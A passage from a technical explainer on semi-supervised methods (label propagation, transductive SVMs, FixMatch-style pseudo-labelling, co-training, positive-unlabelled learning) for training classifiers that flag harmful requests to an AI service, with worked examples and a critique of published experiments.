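|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 1% | 100% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 10% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 100% | 20% |

Setting the wrong share also moves the boundary. With r at 50%, the objective is lowest when the boundary runs through a sparse region that divides the traffic roughly in half, which may be the gap between English and other languages or between programming questions and everything else. There may be too few labelled examples to outweigh the penalty for crossing a dense region.

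A random sample gives an unbiased but imprecise estimate of r. Among 1,000 randomly chosen requests at this prevalence, a team will usually find between 1 and 10 harmful ones, so its estimate could be anything from 0.1% to 1%. With r set to 0.1%, even an otherwise perfect classifier would miss 80% of the harmful requests, and with r set to 1%, half its flags would be wrong.

### Spreading labels along links

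Label propagation avoids the difficult search. In the version of Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, every request, labelled or not, is a node in a graph. The weight of the link between requests i and j depends on the distance between their vectors. With a single length scale σ for every coordinate, it is

wᵢⱼ = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/σ²)

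In large batches the usual practice is to keep only the links from each request to its nearest neighbours. The method fixes, or clamps, the score of each labelled request at 1 for harmful and 0 for benign. It then chooses the remaining scores to minimise

½ Σ wᵢⱼ (f(i) − f(j))²

so that strongly linked requests have similar scores. At the minimum, the score of each unlabelled request equals the weighted average of its neighbours' scores. These averages form a system of linear equations with one exact solution, as long as the links connect every request to some labelled one:

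f_U = (D_UU − W_UU)⁻¹ W_UL f_L

Here f_L contains the known labels and f_U the unknown scores. W_UL contains the weights between unlabelled and labelled requests, and W_UU the weights among unlabelled requests. D_UU is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are the total weights of each unlabelled request's links.

A chain of four requests shows how the formula works. A is a known harmful request, B is a known benign one, and x and y are unlabelled requests between them, in the order A, x, y, B. The links A–x and y–B have weight 1, and the link x–y has weight w. Averaging over neighbours gives

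f(x) = (1 + w·f(y))/(1 + w) and f(y) = w·f(x)/(1 + w)

which solve to f(x) = (1 + w)/(1 + 2w) and f(y) = w/(1 + 2w).

| Weight of the x–y link | Score of x | Score of y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.917 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.524 | 0.476 |

The three rows have the same labels and differ only in the gap between x and y. If the gap is wide, x and y belong to separate clusters and get clearly different scores, but if it is narrow, they form one cluster with contradictory labels at its ends, and both score close to 0.5. Even fairly small differences in distance matter. When all three links have length σ, their weights are equal and x scores 0.667. Stretching the middle link to 1.82σ cuts its weight to a tenth of the others' and raises x's score to 0.917.

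The choice of σ therefore matters too. If σ is very small, the shortest links dominate and each request in effect copies the label of its nearest neighbour. Zhu and his co-authors suggested choosing a separate σ for each coordinate to make the scores as confident as possible. On images of the handwritten digits 1 and 2, with 92 labelled examples, this raised accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 from 94.7% to 98.0%.

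An unlabelled request's score is also the probability that a random walk starting from it reaches a harmful label before a benign one. Each step of the walk follows a link chosen at random, with heavier links more likely to be chosen. A request deep inside a cluster with one harmful label and few links leading out therefore has a high score.

Zhou and co-authors proposed a variant that does not clamp the labels. It repeatedly replaces the scores F with

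αSF + (1 − α)Y

where Y contains the original labels, with zeros for unlabelled requests, and α sets how much the neighbours count relative to those labels. S contains the weights wᵢⱼ, each divided by √(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ is the total weight of request i's links. Because nothing is clamped, correct neighbours can outvote a mistaken label. Zhou and Schölkopf (2004), in *Learning from Labeled and Unlabeled Data Using Random Walks*, gave this method a random-walk interpretation as well.

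Zhu and colleagues tested label propagation on text by classifying messages from pairs of internet discussion groups, such as baseball and hockey, with up to 100 labels for about 2,000 messages. It did much better than two classifiers that used only the labelled messages. The researchers attributed this to people in a discussion quoting one another, so that a chain of quotations links the first message to a much later one on the same topic. Chatbot users seldom quote one another's requests, though those who copy the same prompt template may create similar chains.

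### Where propagation breaks down

Propagation can fail when linked requests often have different labels. *Actions Speak Louder Than Prompts* (Finkelshtein, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2025) used it as a baseline on several networks of documents and products. In four networks whose links mostly joined items of the same class, it labelled 68% to 81% of items correctly. In two networks of web pages whose links mostly joined different classes, it scored about 15% and 14%, worse than random guessing. However, it scored 78.9% on a third web network that had even fewer links within classes. The links in these networks were citations, hyperlinks and similar connections, whereas a provider would have to construct links from the distances between request vectors.

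Rare harms are at a disadvantage even if their requests lie close together. Suppose a batch contains four requests about a new fraud, staff have labelled one of them, and the graph links each request to its ten nearest neighbours. Each of the other three can have at most three fraud neighbours, so at least seven of its links lead elsewhere. If all the links have equal weight and the benign neighbours score 0, the three unlabelled fraud requests each score

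f = (1 + 2f)/10 = 0.125

and a threshold of 0.5 misses them all. If the links within the fraud group are ten times as heavy as the others, the score rises to 0.59. A rare group needs a much clearer gap around it than a common one.

A threshold of 0.5 can also fail in the other direction. In the digit experiments of Zhu and colleagues, nearly all scores were close to 1 before they tuned the weights, and the method labelled most images as the digit 1. The order of the scores was still informative, so the researchers corrected the classification with class mass normalisation. For an estimated harmful share q, it flags request i if

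q·f(i)/Σf > (1 − q)·(1 − f(i))/Σ(1 − f)

where the sums run over all unlabelled requests. The result again depends on the prevalence estimate. If q is 0.5 because the labelled set is balanced, the rule flags every request with an above-average score. In traffic that is 99.5% benign, the average may be close to zero, and a weak link to one harmful example could be enough for a flag.

Hubs are requests that appear among the nearest neighbours of many others, and they tend to arise in high-dimensional spaces. A vague request such as "Rewrite this so that it sounds official" might be similar to both office work and attempts at fraud. If a hub h joins the four-node chain, with links of weight 1 to both x and y, and the x–y weight is 0.1, the score of x falls from 0.917 to 0.727 and the score of y rises from 0.083 to 0.273. A mislabelled hub does more harm, because it passes the wrong label to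 all its neighbours. An attacker could also link clusters by planting requests between them. Dividing each link's weight by √(dᵢdⱼ), as Zhou and co-authors do, reduces a hub's influence. An operator can also keep only the links between requests that are among each other's nearest neighbours.

More unlabelled traffic does not fix these problems, and it creates another. Nadler, Srebro and Zhou (2009) proved in *Semi-Supervised Learning with the Graph Laplacian* that if the number of labels stays fixed while the unlabelled data grow without limit, the scores from the method of Zhu and colleagues become almost the same everywhere in two or more dimensions, except for narrow spikes at the labelled points.

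The chain roughly illustrates the cause if x and y stand for whole clusters, with A and B as the only labelled requests attached to them. If the traffic grows tenfold and the rule for linking by distance stays the same, A has about ten times as many links to its cluster, but the number of possible links between the two clusters grows a hundredfold. The middle weight therefore grows tenfold relative to the outer weights, which is the step from the second row of the table to the third. The random walker then crosses between clusters so many times before finding a label that its starting point no longer affects which label it finds.

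The proof uses the objective that the method minimises. In d > 2 dimensions, a score that is flat except for a spike of radius ε at a labelled point has an objective value of at most a constant times ε^(d−2). In ten dimensions, halving the radius divides this bound by 256. Narrow spikes therefore add almost nothing to the objective, so minimising it does not require spreading a label beyond the labelled request.

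Nadler and his co-authors demonstrated the effect with 3,000 points in a plane, drawn from two bell-shaped clusters with two labelled points in each. The labels were −1 and 1, so the natural threshold was zero, but at that threshold the exact solution misclassified 45% of the points. A better threshold gave sensible results, but choosing it is hard when the class sizes are unknown. A provider could instead use only the ranking, with staff reading requests from the highest score down and stopping when harmful ones become scarce.

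Belkin and Niyogi's alternative avoids this degeneration. It computes the scores as a weighted sum of the first few eigenvectors of D − W, which vary slowly across the graph, and uses the labels only to choose the weights. When clusters are well separated, these eigenvectors are nearly constant within each cluster. However, they are likely to reflect the largest divisions in the traffic, so a fraud that accounts for 0.1% of requests may not show up in the first few.

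### Requests that arrive after the batch is solved

Despite its name, the transductive support vector machine can score later requests without retraining. It produces w and b, so the provider only has to calculate w·x + b for the new request's vector x. For this reason, Chapelle and colleagues prefer to call it a semi-supervised support vector machine.

Label propagation produces scores for the batch but no formula for other requests. The simplest extension is to find the new request's neighbours in the old batch and take the weighted average of their scores:

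f(new) = Σ wⱼ f(j)/Σ wⱼ

Scoring a new request by averaging the scores of similar older requests requires a search for similar vectors each time and leaves the old scores unchanged. If 100 requests about a new fraud arrive, each receives an average from older, unrelated traffic, and the links among the 100 have no effect until the provider recomputes the scores on a graph that includes them.

Solving label propagation exactly is impractical for large batches because the inverse matrix for 1 million requests has 10¹² entries, which take up 8 terabytes at eight bytes each. An iterative version repeatedly replaces every unlabelled score with the average of its neighbours. It converges to the same answer and needs to store only the links, but running it on the whole graph after each new batch still repeats most of the work.

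*DynLP* (Shovan, Khanda and colleagues, 2026) restricts the repetition to the parts of the graph that a new batch affects. It groups similar new items and gives each group a starting score based on its links to labelled items. It then updates the new items and their neighbours, and passes a change on only if it exceeds a set threshold. It also handles deletions, which a provider needs if it discards old logs. On average, it ran 13 times as fast as existing methods. On a single data-centre processor, it labelled 50,000 film reviews in about 0.9 seconds and a random graph with 50 million nodes in about 82 seconds.

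At those speeds, computing time need not stop a provider from updating its labels regularly, but the supply of known labels is a more serious limit. Shovan and colleagues assumed that 1% of items had known labels, which would mean 500,000 labelled examples for 50 million requests. A provider with that much traffic and only a few hundred labels would be much closer to the degenerate case.

### Tests on spam and short texts

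The most relevant evidence on how well these methods perform comes from experiments on spam and ordinary text classification. None of these experiments tested the methods on harmful requests to an AI system.

In 2006 a European machine learning conference held a competition on personalised spam filtering. According to the call for participation (Bickel, 2006, *ECML-PKDD Discovery Challenge 2006*), some users were spending extra time labelling their own mail to train local filters, and e-mail providers wanted to spare them the work. Bickel and Scheffer point out in *Dirichlet-Enhanced Spam Filtering Based on Biased Samples* that public collections of labelled mail, the obvious substitute, do not represent most people's inboxes. The competition therefore supplied labelled messages together with unlabelled inboxes that differed from them. One task had 4,000 labelled messages and three unlabelled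 inboxes of 2,500 messages each. The other had only 100 labelled messages and 15 unlabelled inboxes of 400 messages each.

In *A semi-supervised Spam mail detector*, Pfahringer found that an ordinary support vector machine misclassified 0.95% of held-out messages from the labelled collection, but 20.56% of messages from another mailbox in the tuning data. He then combined a supervised classifier with the method of Zhou and co-authors. The classifier gave every unlabelled message a provisional score, and propagation over each message's 100 nearest neighbours smoothed out disagreements between similar messages. Accuracy rose only modestly, while AUROC usually improved much more, which means that propagation improved the ranking of messages more than their classification at a fixed threshold.

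Other entrants also used the unlabelled mail successfully. Zien (2006), in *Semi-Supervised Support Vector Machines and Application to Spam Filtering*, reported excellent results from transductive support vector machines, as long as the difference between the labelled and unlabelled mail was handled properly. Cormack, in *Harnessing Unlabeled Examples through Iterative Application of Dynamic Markov Modeling*, pooled all the test inboxes and repeatedly applied a model that predicts text one bit at a time.

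Two years later, *Semi-supervised spam filtering* (2008) reported that the competition's results did not reproduce on two other collections of mail, from 2005 and 2007. Self-training and transductive support vector machines produced worse filters than supervised learning from the labelled messages alone. Spam is closer to harmful requests than handwritten digits are, since its senders also try to evade filters, but it makes up a much larger share of e-mail than 0.5%. Since these methods can do worse than a supervised filter even on spam, a provider needs a labelled test set from its own traffic before relying on them.

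A more recent experiment used vectors from modern language models. Colombo, Pellegrain and colleagues (2023), in *Transductive Learning for Textual Few-Shot Classification in API-based Embedding Models*, studied a customer who can obtain vectors from an outside company's model but cannot alter the model. The customer has 5 or 10 labelled texts for each of 5 or 10 classes, which might be emotions or types of banking question, along with a batch of unlabelled texts. The researchers trained a small classifier on the vectors to fit the labels and, at the same time, to maximise

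H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

over the unlabelled batch, where H is entropy, a measure of how evenly a prediction spreads over the classes. The second term favours confident predictions for individual texts, and the first favours using all the classes equally across the batch. Their own variant approximates this quantity without any weights to tune.

On average across all datasets and language models, the variant raised F1 by 2.6 to 5.1 percentage points over a linear classifier trained on the labels alone. With vectors from OpenAI's text-davinci model, the gain was about 2 points. The gain also varied by dataset, with 6.5 points for banking questions but only 1.5 for tweets. Colombo and colleagues suggest that transduction helps most where the supervised classifier is already good, because the vectors then separate the classes well. If so, a provider whose vectors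 reflect topic more than harm would gain little.

The batches in these experiments contained equal numbers of texts from every class, so favouring equal use of the classes was correct. It was also essential, because when the researchers kept only the term for confident predictions, F1 with the text-davinci vectors fell to about 20% with five classes and 10% with ten. Those scores are what one would expect from putting every text in the same class. For a batch with 0.5% harmful requests, however, the correct labelling has a class entropy of 0.045 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split, so the term favouring equal use would reward flagging thousands of benign requests. A provider could replace that term with a penalty for departing from an estimated prevalence, but errors in the estimate would carry over into the labels, as they do with r.

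## Pseudo-labels and consistency under rewording

Self-training trains a classifier on pseudo-labels, which are labels the classifier itself has assigned to unlabelled requests. Transductive support vector machines and label propagation use a fixed vector for each request, but self-training can also adjust the neural network that produces the vectors. The resulting classifier is inductive, meaning it can label new requests, so a provider can use it directly as a live filter.

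### Learning from the classifier's own guesses

In its basic form, self-training has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled requests.
2. Score the unlabelled requests.
3. Where the classifier is confident enough, adopt its answer as a pseudo-label, and ignore the other requests.
4. Retrain on the labels and pseudo-labels together, then return to step 2.

The idea of pseudo-labels dates from the 1960s. Neural network training usually involves pseudo-labelling and learning from one small batch of requests at a time, so the pseudo-labels change throughout training.

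The loss on a pseudo-labelled request is −ln of the probability the classifier gives to the pseudo-label. A request that scores 0.97 gets the pseudo-label "harmful" and a loss of −ln 0.97 ≈ 0.03. Training pushes the score towards 1, which teaches the classifier very little.

Entropy minimisation has almost the same effect without assigning labels. For each unlabelled request with score q, it adds to the loss the entropy

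−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

which is 0.69 at a score of 0.5, 0.13 at 0.97, and 0 at a score of 0 or 1. Reducing the entropy moves the decision boundary away from unlabelled requests, so the method relies on low-density separation, as transductive support vector machines do, and it has a similar trivial solution in which every request gets the same label.

### FixMatch on a single batch

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer to an example and to an altered copy of it. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, combined this with pseudo-labels. Their method makes two copies of each unlabelled example, one lightly altered and one strongly altered. If the prediction for the light copy is confident enough, it becomes a pseudo-label, and the network learns to give the same label to the strong copy. The full loss is

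(1/B) Σ H(yᵢ, p(α(xᵢ))) + λ · (1/μB) Σ 1[max p(α(uⱼ)) ≥ τ] · H(ŷⱼ, p(A(uⱼ)))

The first sum runs over B labelled examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ, and the second over μB unlabelled examples uⱼ. The light alteration is α, the strong one is A, and p gives the network's predicted probabilities. H(y, p) is −ln of the probability p gives to y. The pseudo-label ŷⱼ is the more probable label for the lightly altered copy, and the bracket equals 1 if that label's probability reaches the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The constant λ sets the weight of the unlabelled examples.

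With two classes and a threshold of 0.95, a request receives a pseudo-label only if its light copy scores at least 0.95 or at most 0.05. The table shows a batch with four unlabelled requests.

| Score of light copy | Pseudo-label | Score of strong copy | Loss added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | harmful | 0.60 | −ln 0.60 = 0.51 |
| 0.80 | none | any | 0 |
| 0.02 | benign | 0.10 | −ln 0.90 = 0.11 |
| 0.01 | benign | 0.70 | −ln 0.30 = 1.20 |

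The unlabelled part of the loss is the average over all four requests, about 0.46. In the first row, the loss is 17 times what plain self-training would give for the same request, because the classifier has not yet recognised the reworded version as harmful. The last row has the largest loss, which may correct a false alarm on an oddly worded benign request or teach the classifier to miss a harmful one.

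Sohn and colleagues tested FixMatch on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, where it reached 94.93% accuracy with 250 labels and 88.61% with 40. With one label per category, the median accuracy was 78% when the labelled pictures were the most typical of their categories, but training on outliers gave 10%, which is chance. A threshold of 0.95 gave the lowest error, and low thresholds raised it by more than 1.5 percentage points, so Sohn and colleagues concluded that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than their number.

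Text has no obvious counterpart to shifting a photograph by a few pixels. In *MultiMatch*, Sirbu, Popovici and colleagues (2025) left the text unchanged for the light copy, a choice they called suboptimal. For the strong copy, they used software to translate the text into another language and back (back-translation). With 20 labelled film reviews, FixMatch cut the error rate for classifying reviews as positive or negative from 20.3% to 7.7%, but with 40 labelled news articles in four topics, it raised the error rate from 15.1% to 30.2%.

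### How confident mistakes reinforce themselves

Suppose a new kind of fraud request scores 0.03 and its reworded copy scores 0.30. The pseudo-label is "benign", and the loss of −ln 0.70 = 0.36 pushes the copy's score down. Similar fraud requests then score lower too. Some of them fall below the 0.05 threshold and are also pseudo-labelled "benign", and training on them lowers the scores further. The threshold depends only on the classifier's confidence, and the unlabelled requests have no true labels to correct a confident mistake.

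*MarginMatch* (Sosea and Caragea, 2023) shows photographs that FixMatch still gave the wrong pseudo-label at the end of training. The risk of wrong pseudo-labels is greatest early in training, when the classifier has learned least. *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification* (2025) makes this point about every method that relies on one model for its pseudo-labels, including those that give doubtful examples a lower weight instead of discarding them.

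MarginMatch also uses earlier predictions. For each unlabelled example, it calculates a pseudo-margin, the gap between the network's raw output for the pseudo-label and its highest raw output for any other label. With two classes, this equals ln(q/(1 − q)) for a harmful pseudo-label, where q is the score. The method averages the pseudo-margin over training and skips examples whose average is too low.

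Suppose one request scores 0.20, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.97 in four successive rounds, and another scores 0.90, 0.93, 0.95 and 0.97. FixMatch treats them the same in the last round, but their average pseudo-margins are about 0.27 and 2.80, so MarginMatch could discard the first request and keep the second.

Sosea and Caragea set the cut-off by assigning 5% of the unlabelled examples to a made-up extra class, so that all of these labels are wrong. A pseudo-label is used only if its average margin is higher than those of 95% of the deliberately wrong labels. This catches sudden changes of prediction but misses a fraud request that has scored 0.03 since the first round, because its average margin for "benign" is high.

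MultiMatch replaces the network's single output with three, called heads, which share the rest of the network. Each head learns from pseudo-labels provided by the other two. MultiMatch uses a head's average margin to decide whether that head is confident.

- If both heads are confident and agree, the example has a weight of 1.
- If only one head is confident, its answer becomes the pseudo-label and the example has a weight of 3, because Sirbu and colleagues regard such examples as difficult but useful.
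- If neither is confident, or both are confident but disagree, the example has a weight of 0.

MarginMatch and MultiMatch also lower the confidence threshold for classes that the network seldom predicts. The aim is to learn more from difficult classes, but for rare harms this could make the threshold useless. MarginMatch multiplies the base threshold by the number of confident predictions in a class and divides it by the number in the most common class. If 0.5% of confident predictions are "harmful", a base threshold of 0.95 becomes 0.95 × 0.005/0.995, or about 0.005. A request needs a score above 0.5 to get a harmful pseudo-label, so this threshold would never reject one, leaving only the margin test as a filter.

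None of this solves the problem of a rare class. Sirbu and colleagues repeated the film review experiment with 1,000 labelled reviews from one class and 10 from the other, and the same 100-to-1 ratio in the unlabelled set. FixMatch, MarginMatch and MultiMatch all had error rates between 49% and 50%, about what a classifier would get by giving every review the same label. Adding a classifier that gave both classes equal weight reduced the lowest error rate only to 45.0%. The imbalance is greater still when 0.5% of requests are harmful, with 199 benign requests for each harmful one.

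A provider might label equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests to avoid a shortage of harmful examples, but the class proportions in the labelled set would then differ from those in the unlabelled traffic. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Calibrating Pseudo-Labeling with Class Distribution for Semi-supervised Text Classification* that pseudo-labels can lean towards the majority class in this situation and that the errors then spread. They propose estimating the class proportions and using the estimate to restrain the majority class. An older remedy, distribution alignment, pushes the class proportions of the predictions towards those of the labelled set. It reduced FixMatch's error on 100 categories of photographs from almost 50% to 40%. But if the labelled set is balanced and harmful requests are rare, it would push the classifier towards flagging half the traffic, as a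 wrong value of r does in a transductive support vector machine.

### When rewording changes the intent

Consistency training applies the smoothness assumption. *Progressive Class Semantic Matching for Semi-supervised Text Classification* (2022) describes it as requiring the model to be consistent in the neighbourhood of each example. With text, the choice of rewording tool determines which requests count as neighbours, whether or not their vectors were close together before training.

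A small change in wording can move a request across the boundary between harmful and harmless. Suppose back-translation turns "Write a message that appears to come from a bank and asks for the customer's PIN" into "Write a message to a bank about a customer's PIN". If the original scores 0.97, the classifier learns to flag the harmless version too. In the other direction, if rewording drops the last word of "How do I kill a Python process?", the classifier learns to treat a question about killing an animal as an ordinary programming question. The guarantee Wei and co-authors proved for self-training requires that neighbouring examples almost never belong to different classes, and careless rewording breaks this condition.

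Making only tiny changes is also risky. When Sohn and colleagues used the light alteration for both copies of each photograph, accuracy peaked at 45% and then collapsed to 12%. A useful rewording must change the text substantially while preserving the intent, which in a disguised request may depend on a few words.

### The experiment on harmful prompts

Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025) applied these methods to harmful requests in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*, and knew of no earlier study that had done so. Two of them had also worked on MultiMatch. The team fine-tuned two copies of DeBERTa-v3-base, a language model with about 180 million parameters, one to classify prompts and the other to classify responses.

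The data came from WildGuardMix, a public collection of prompts and responses. After filtering, the training pool contained 77,013 prompts, and a separate pool contained 34,038 prompts paired with responses. The researchers kept the labels of 200 or 2,000 randomly chosen examples, half of them harmful, and treated the rest as unlabelled. They repeated each run with three random selections of labelled examples and reported the average F1 on the harmful class.

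They compared two ways of rewording. The first was back-translation through Russian, German, French and Romanian. They reported that the rewordings were either too simple or, with languages such as Russian, completely different from the original text. For the second, they prompted two small language models that would not refuse harmful material to replace any words or phrases that had a harmful connotation with alternatives that kept the same intent. The models also lightly paraphrased the rest.

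The table gives the prompt classifiers' F1 scores in per cent, with the number of labels and the test set in the column headings. Every classifier was trained on WildGuardMix, so the scores on OpenAI's moderation set and Aegis 2.0, a collection of conversations with language models, measure how well the classifiers generalize to other data.

| Method | Rewording | 200, WildGuard | 200, OpenAI | 200, Aegis | 2,000, WildGuard | 2,000, OpenAI | 2,000, Aegis |
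|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | none | 74.8 | 53.1 | 64.2 | 82.8 | 65.9 | 76.9 |
| FixMatch | back-translation | 74.6 | 54.4 | 54.6 | 84.6 | 62.8 | 74.9 |
| MarginMatch | back-translation | 76.7 | 51.8 | 57.0 | 83.6 | 62.7 | 72.5 |
| MultiMatch | back-translation | 78.0 | 54.7 | 57.1 | 84.0 | 63.0 | 74.2 |
| FixMatch | language model | 78.3 | 54.4 | 67.0 | 85.4 | 59.5 | 77.6 |
| MarginMatch | language model | 78.3 | 58.3 | 67.0 | 85.5 | 57.9 | 76.2 |
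| MultiMatch | language model | 79.5 | 58.9 | 67.2 | 85.6 | 58.5 | 77.6 |

On WildGuard's own test set, MultiMatch with model-written rewordings raised F1 over ordinary supervised training from 74.8% to 79.5% with 200 labels, and from 82.8% to 85.6% with 2,000. A supervised classifier trained on all 77,013 labels scored 87.0%, which is 1.4 points above MultiMatch with 2,000 labels and 4.2 points above ordinary training on the same 2,000.

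The rewording method mattered more than the choice of algorithm. With 2,000 labels and model-written rewordings, the three algorithms scored within 0.2 points of one another, or a handful of prompts in a test set of 1,696. On Aegis, every algorithm scored worse with back-translation than supervised training did at both label counts, by as much as 9.6 points. Model-written rewordings raised scores there by about 3 points with 200 labels and by less than 1 point with 2,000.

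The response classifiers gave less consistent results. With 2,000 labels, the best semi-supervised F1 on WildGuard was 70.9%, against 68.9% for supervised training and 72.1% with all labels. With 200 labels, FixMatch with back-translation beat supervised training by about 7 points on two outside test sets. On one of them, XSTest, MarginMatch did up to 9.1 points worse than supervised training, and it did worse with both kinds of rewording. Dinută and colleagues suggest that their small language models sometimes produced noisy rewordings of the responses. The largest gains come from picking the best of six variants after seeing the test results, which a provider could not do without its own labelled test set.

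### Would the gains carry over to a live service?

On OpenAI's moderation set, all six semi-supervised variants trained with 2,000 labels scored below the supervised classifier's 65.9%. Those using back-translation scored about 3 points lower, and those using model-written rewordings scored 6 to 8 points lower. Ten times as many labels raised the supervised classifier's score by 12.8 points, while the score of MultiMatch with model-written rewordings fell from 58.9% to 58.5%.

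Dinută and colleagues offer two explanations for the shortfall. Their model is small and may generalise less well than the larger ones that developers usually fine-tune for this task, and their labelled and unlabelled examples came from the same dataset, WildGuardMix. Model size cannot account for the shortfall by itself, because the supervised classifier used the same model. The second explanation fits the results better, because training on some 75,000 unlabelled examples from WildGuardMix may have fitted the classifier more closely to patterns specific to that dataset. The researchers did not report how a classifier trained on all the labels performs on OpenAI's set, so it isn't clear whether pseudo-labels caused the shortfall or whether more training on WildGuardMix would have caused it anyway. They recommend drawing unlabelled data from several sources.

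The unlabelled pool also had a much higher proportion of harmful prompts than real traffic. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) lists the sources of its 86,759 training items, and by those counts between 53% and 57% have harmful prompts. The figure is a range because the paper does not give the split for 3,501 items. Dinută and colleagues filtered out only about 1% of the items, so the proportion in their pool must have been similar. About 40,000 of their unlabelled prompts were harmful, whereas the same amount of traffic at a prevalence of 0.5% would contain about 375.

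This difference affects how accurate the pseudo-labels are. Suppose an early classifier confidently flags half of the harmful requests and 1% of the benign ones. In a pool that is 53% harmful, about 98% of the requests it flags are harmful. In traffic that is 0.5% harmful, only about 20% are, so most of the "harmful" examples it then trains on would be its own false positives.

At that prevalence, a team would also have to read about 20,000 random requests to assemble a balanced set of 200 labels, and about 200,000 for the set of 2,000. Dinută and colleagues also set aside 8,557 labelled prompts for validation, which a provider with only 200 labels could not do. Validation data is normally used to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

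Only 1,888 of the 86,759 items (2.2%) are prompts from real conversations, and language models wrote most of the rest. When Rao and colleagues removed these real prompts from their own classifier's training data, its F1 on ToxicChat's real requests fell by 10.3 points. Real unlabelled traffic might therefore be more useful than the experiment's pool, even though it contains far fewer harmful requests. Dinută and colleagues did not test this.

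Some of the improvement may come from the models that wrote the rewordings. They had 3 and 7 billion parameters, many times more than the classifier, and their instructions required them to recognise harmful phrases. The supervised classifier was trained without rewordings. Training it on reworded copies of its 200 or 2,000 labelled prompts would have shown how much the unlabelled prompts contributed beyond the rewordings.

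F1 alone does not show whether any of these classifiers could be used on a busy service. On a test set that is half harmful, an F1 of 85.6% could mean a recall of 85.6% with a false positive rate of 14.4%, or a recall of 75% with a false positive rate of about 0.23%. At 0.5% prevalence, about 3% of flags would be correct in the first case and about 62% in the second. Dinută and colleagues give no recall at a fixed low false positive rate, so a provider cannot tell which case is closer to their classifiers' performance. The experiment is good evidence that unlabelled prompts and careful rewording can help when harmful prompts are plentiful and the test data resemble the training data, but it gives little reason to expect the same gain from raw traffic.

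### The request and the response as two views

Co-training, which Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell proposed in 1998, is meant to avoid confident mistakes by using two classifiers trained on different parts, or views, of each example. In a provider's logs, the obvious views are the request and the model's response. One classifier learns from the labelled requests and the other from the responses to them. Each then pseudo-labels the unlabelled exchanges it is most confident about, and the other trains on them. Afterwards the provider can use the request classifier alone as an input guard, which runs before the model has responded.

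The original argument requires each view to be sufficient to determine the label. It also requires the views to be independent once the label is known:

P(request, response | label) = P(request | label) · P(response | label)

Among harmful exchanges, for example, knowing the request should reveal nothing further about the response. This independence matters because it spreads one classifier's mistakes randomly over the inputs the other learns from. Suppose the request classifier assigns 1,000 harmful pseudo-labels and 100 are wrong. If the errors are spread over all kinds of responses, correct labels outnumber them nine to one in every kind, and the response classifier can learn the right rule. If all 100 errors are chemistry homework requests, their responses also look alike, and the response classifier learns to label explanations of chemistry as harmful.

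Requests and responses are far from independent, because the model writes the response from the request and the two share a topic, a language and often a tone. Co-training can still help if the request and response classifiers tend to fail on different exchanges. It is most promising when the model complies with a disguised request, since the request may read like fiction while the response contains plain instructions for making a weapon. A refusal is less useful because it mainly shows that the model treated the request as harmful. The request classifier would therefore learn to copy the model's decisions, including its refusals of innocent questions.

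The response is not always sufficient either. In a co-training system, the response classifier would have to predict the label of the request, but a harmful request may get a harmless response, such as a refusal. Rao and colleagues label the harmfulness of prompts and responses separately for this reason. Requests that an existing filter has blocked have no response at all.

No published work appears to have tested co-training with these two views for detecting harmful requests. Dinută and colleagues trained their prompt and response classifiers separately. MultiMatch is partly based on co-training, but its three heads take the same text as input and share a network, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. When Sirbu and colleagues tested an earlier method that relied only on agreement between heads, it rejected less than 1% of pseudo-labels on a set of news articles and accepted many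 wrong ones.

WildGuardMix would be a poor dataset for such a test, even though it contains both requests and responses. For most of the paired prompts, Rao and colleagues produced one refusal and one compliant answer by telling the models which to give. A refusal in their data is therefore almost no evidence that the prompt was harmful, though in a live service it is often strong evidence. A fair test would need logged exchanges in which the model wasn't told whether to refuse.

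## Learning from known examples of one class and unlabelled traffic

Self-training and label propagation start from labelled examples of both classes, but a provider may have confirmed examples of only one. Abuse investigations, account bans and user reports produce a set of confirmed harmful requests, but no similar process confirms benign ones. The remaining traffic is unlabelled, and a small, unknown share of it is harmful. Positive-unlabelled learning trains a classifier from examples of one class, here the harmful one, and an unlabelled mixture of both. A provider with no confirmed cases can rely only on patterns in the unlabelled traffic.

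Staff could read a few hundred random requests, and nearly all would be benign. But most would be easy cases, and few would be benign requests that look harmful, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses. A large log contains many more of these, mixed in with the harmful requests they resemble.

### Measuring false alarms without benign examples

The risk of a classifier f is its average loss over the traffic. Let ℓ(f, +1) be its loss on a request if the request is harmful, and ℓ(f, −1) its loss if the request is benign. With E_P, E_N and E_U for averages over harmful requests, benign requests and all traffic, the risk is

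R(f) = π E_P[ℓ(f, +1)] + (1 − π) E_N[ℓ(f, −1)]

The benign part seems to require benign examples. But traffic is a mixture of the two classes, so the loss from calling all of it benign also has two parts:

E_U[ℓ(f, −1)] = π E_P[ℓ(f, −1)] + (1 − π) E_N[ℓ(f, −1)]

Solving for the benign part and substituting it into the risk gives

R(f) = π E_P[ℓ(f, +1)] + E_U[ℓ(f, −1)] − π E_P[ℓ(f, −1)]

A provider can estimate every term from confirmed harmful requests and unlabelled traffic if it knows π and if the confirmed requests are a random sample of all harmful ones.

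The same subtraction gives a filter's false positive rate without any labelled benign requests. Suppose π is 0.5%, and a filter flags 1.445% of traffic and catches 90% of the confirmed cases. Correct flags make up 0.005 × 0.9 = 0.45% of traffic, so the remaining 0.995% must be false alarms. Dividing by the benign share of 99.5% gives a false positive rate of 1%.

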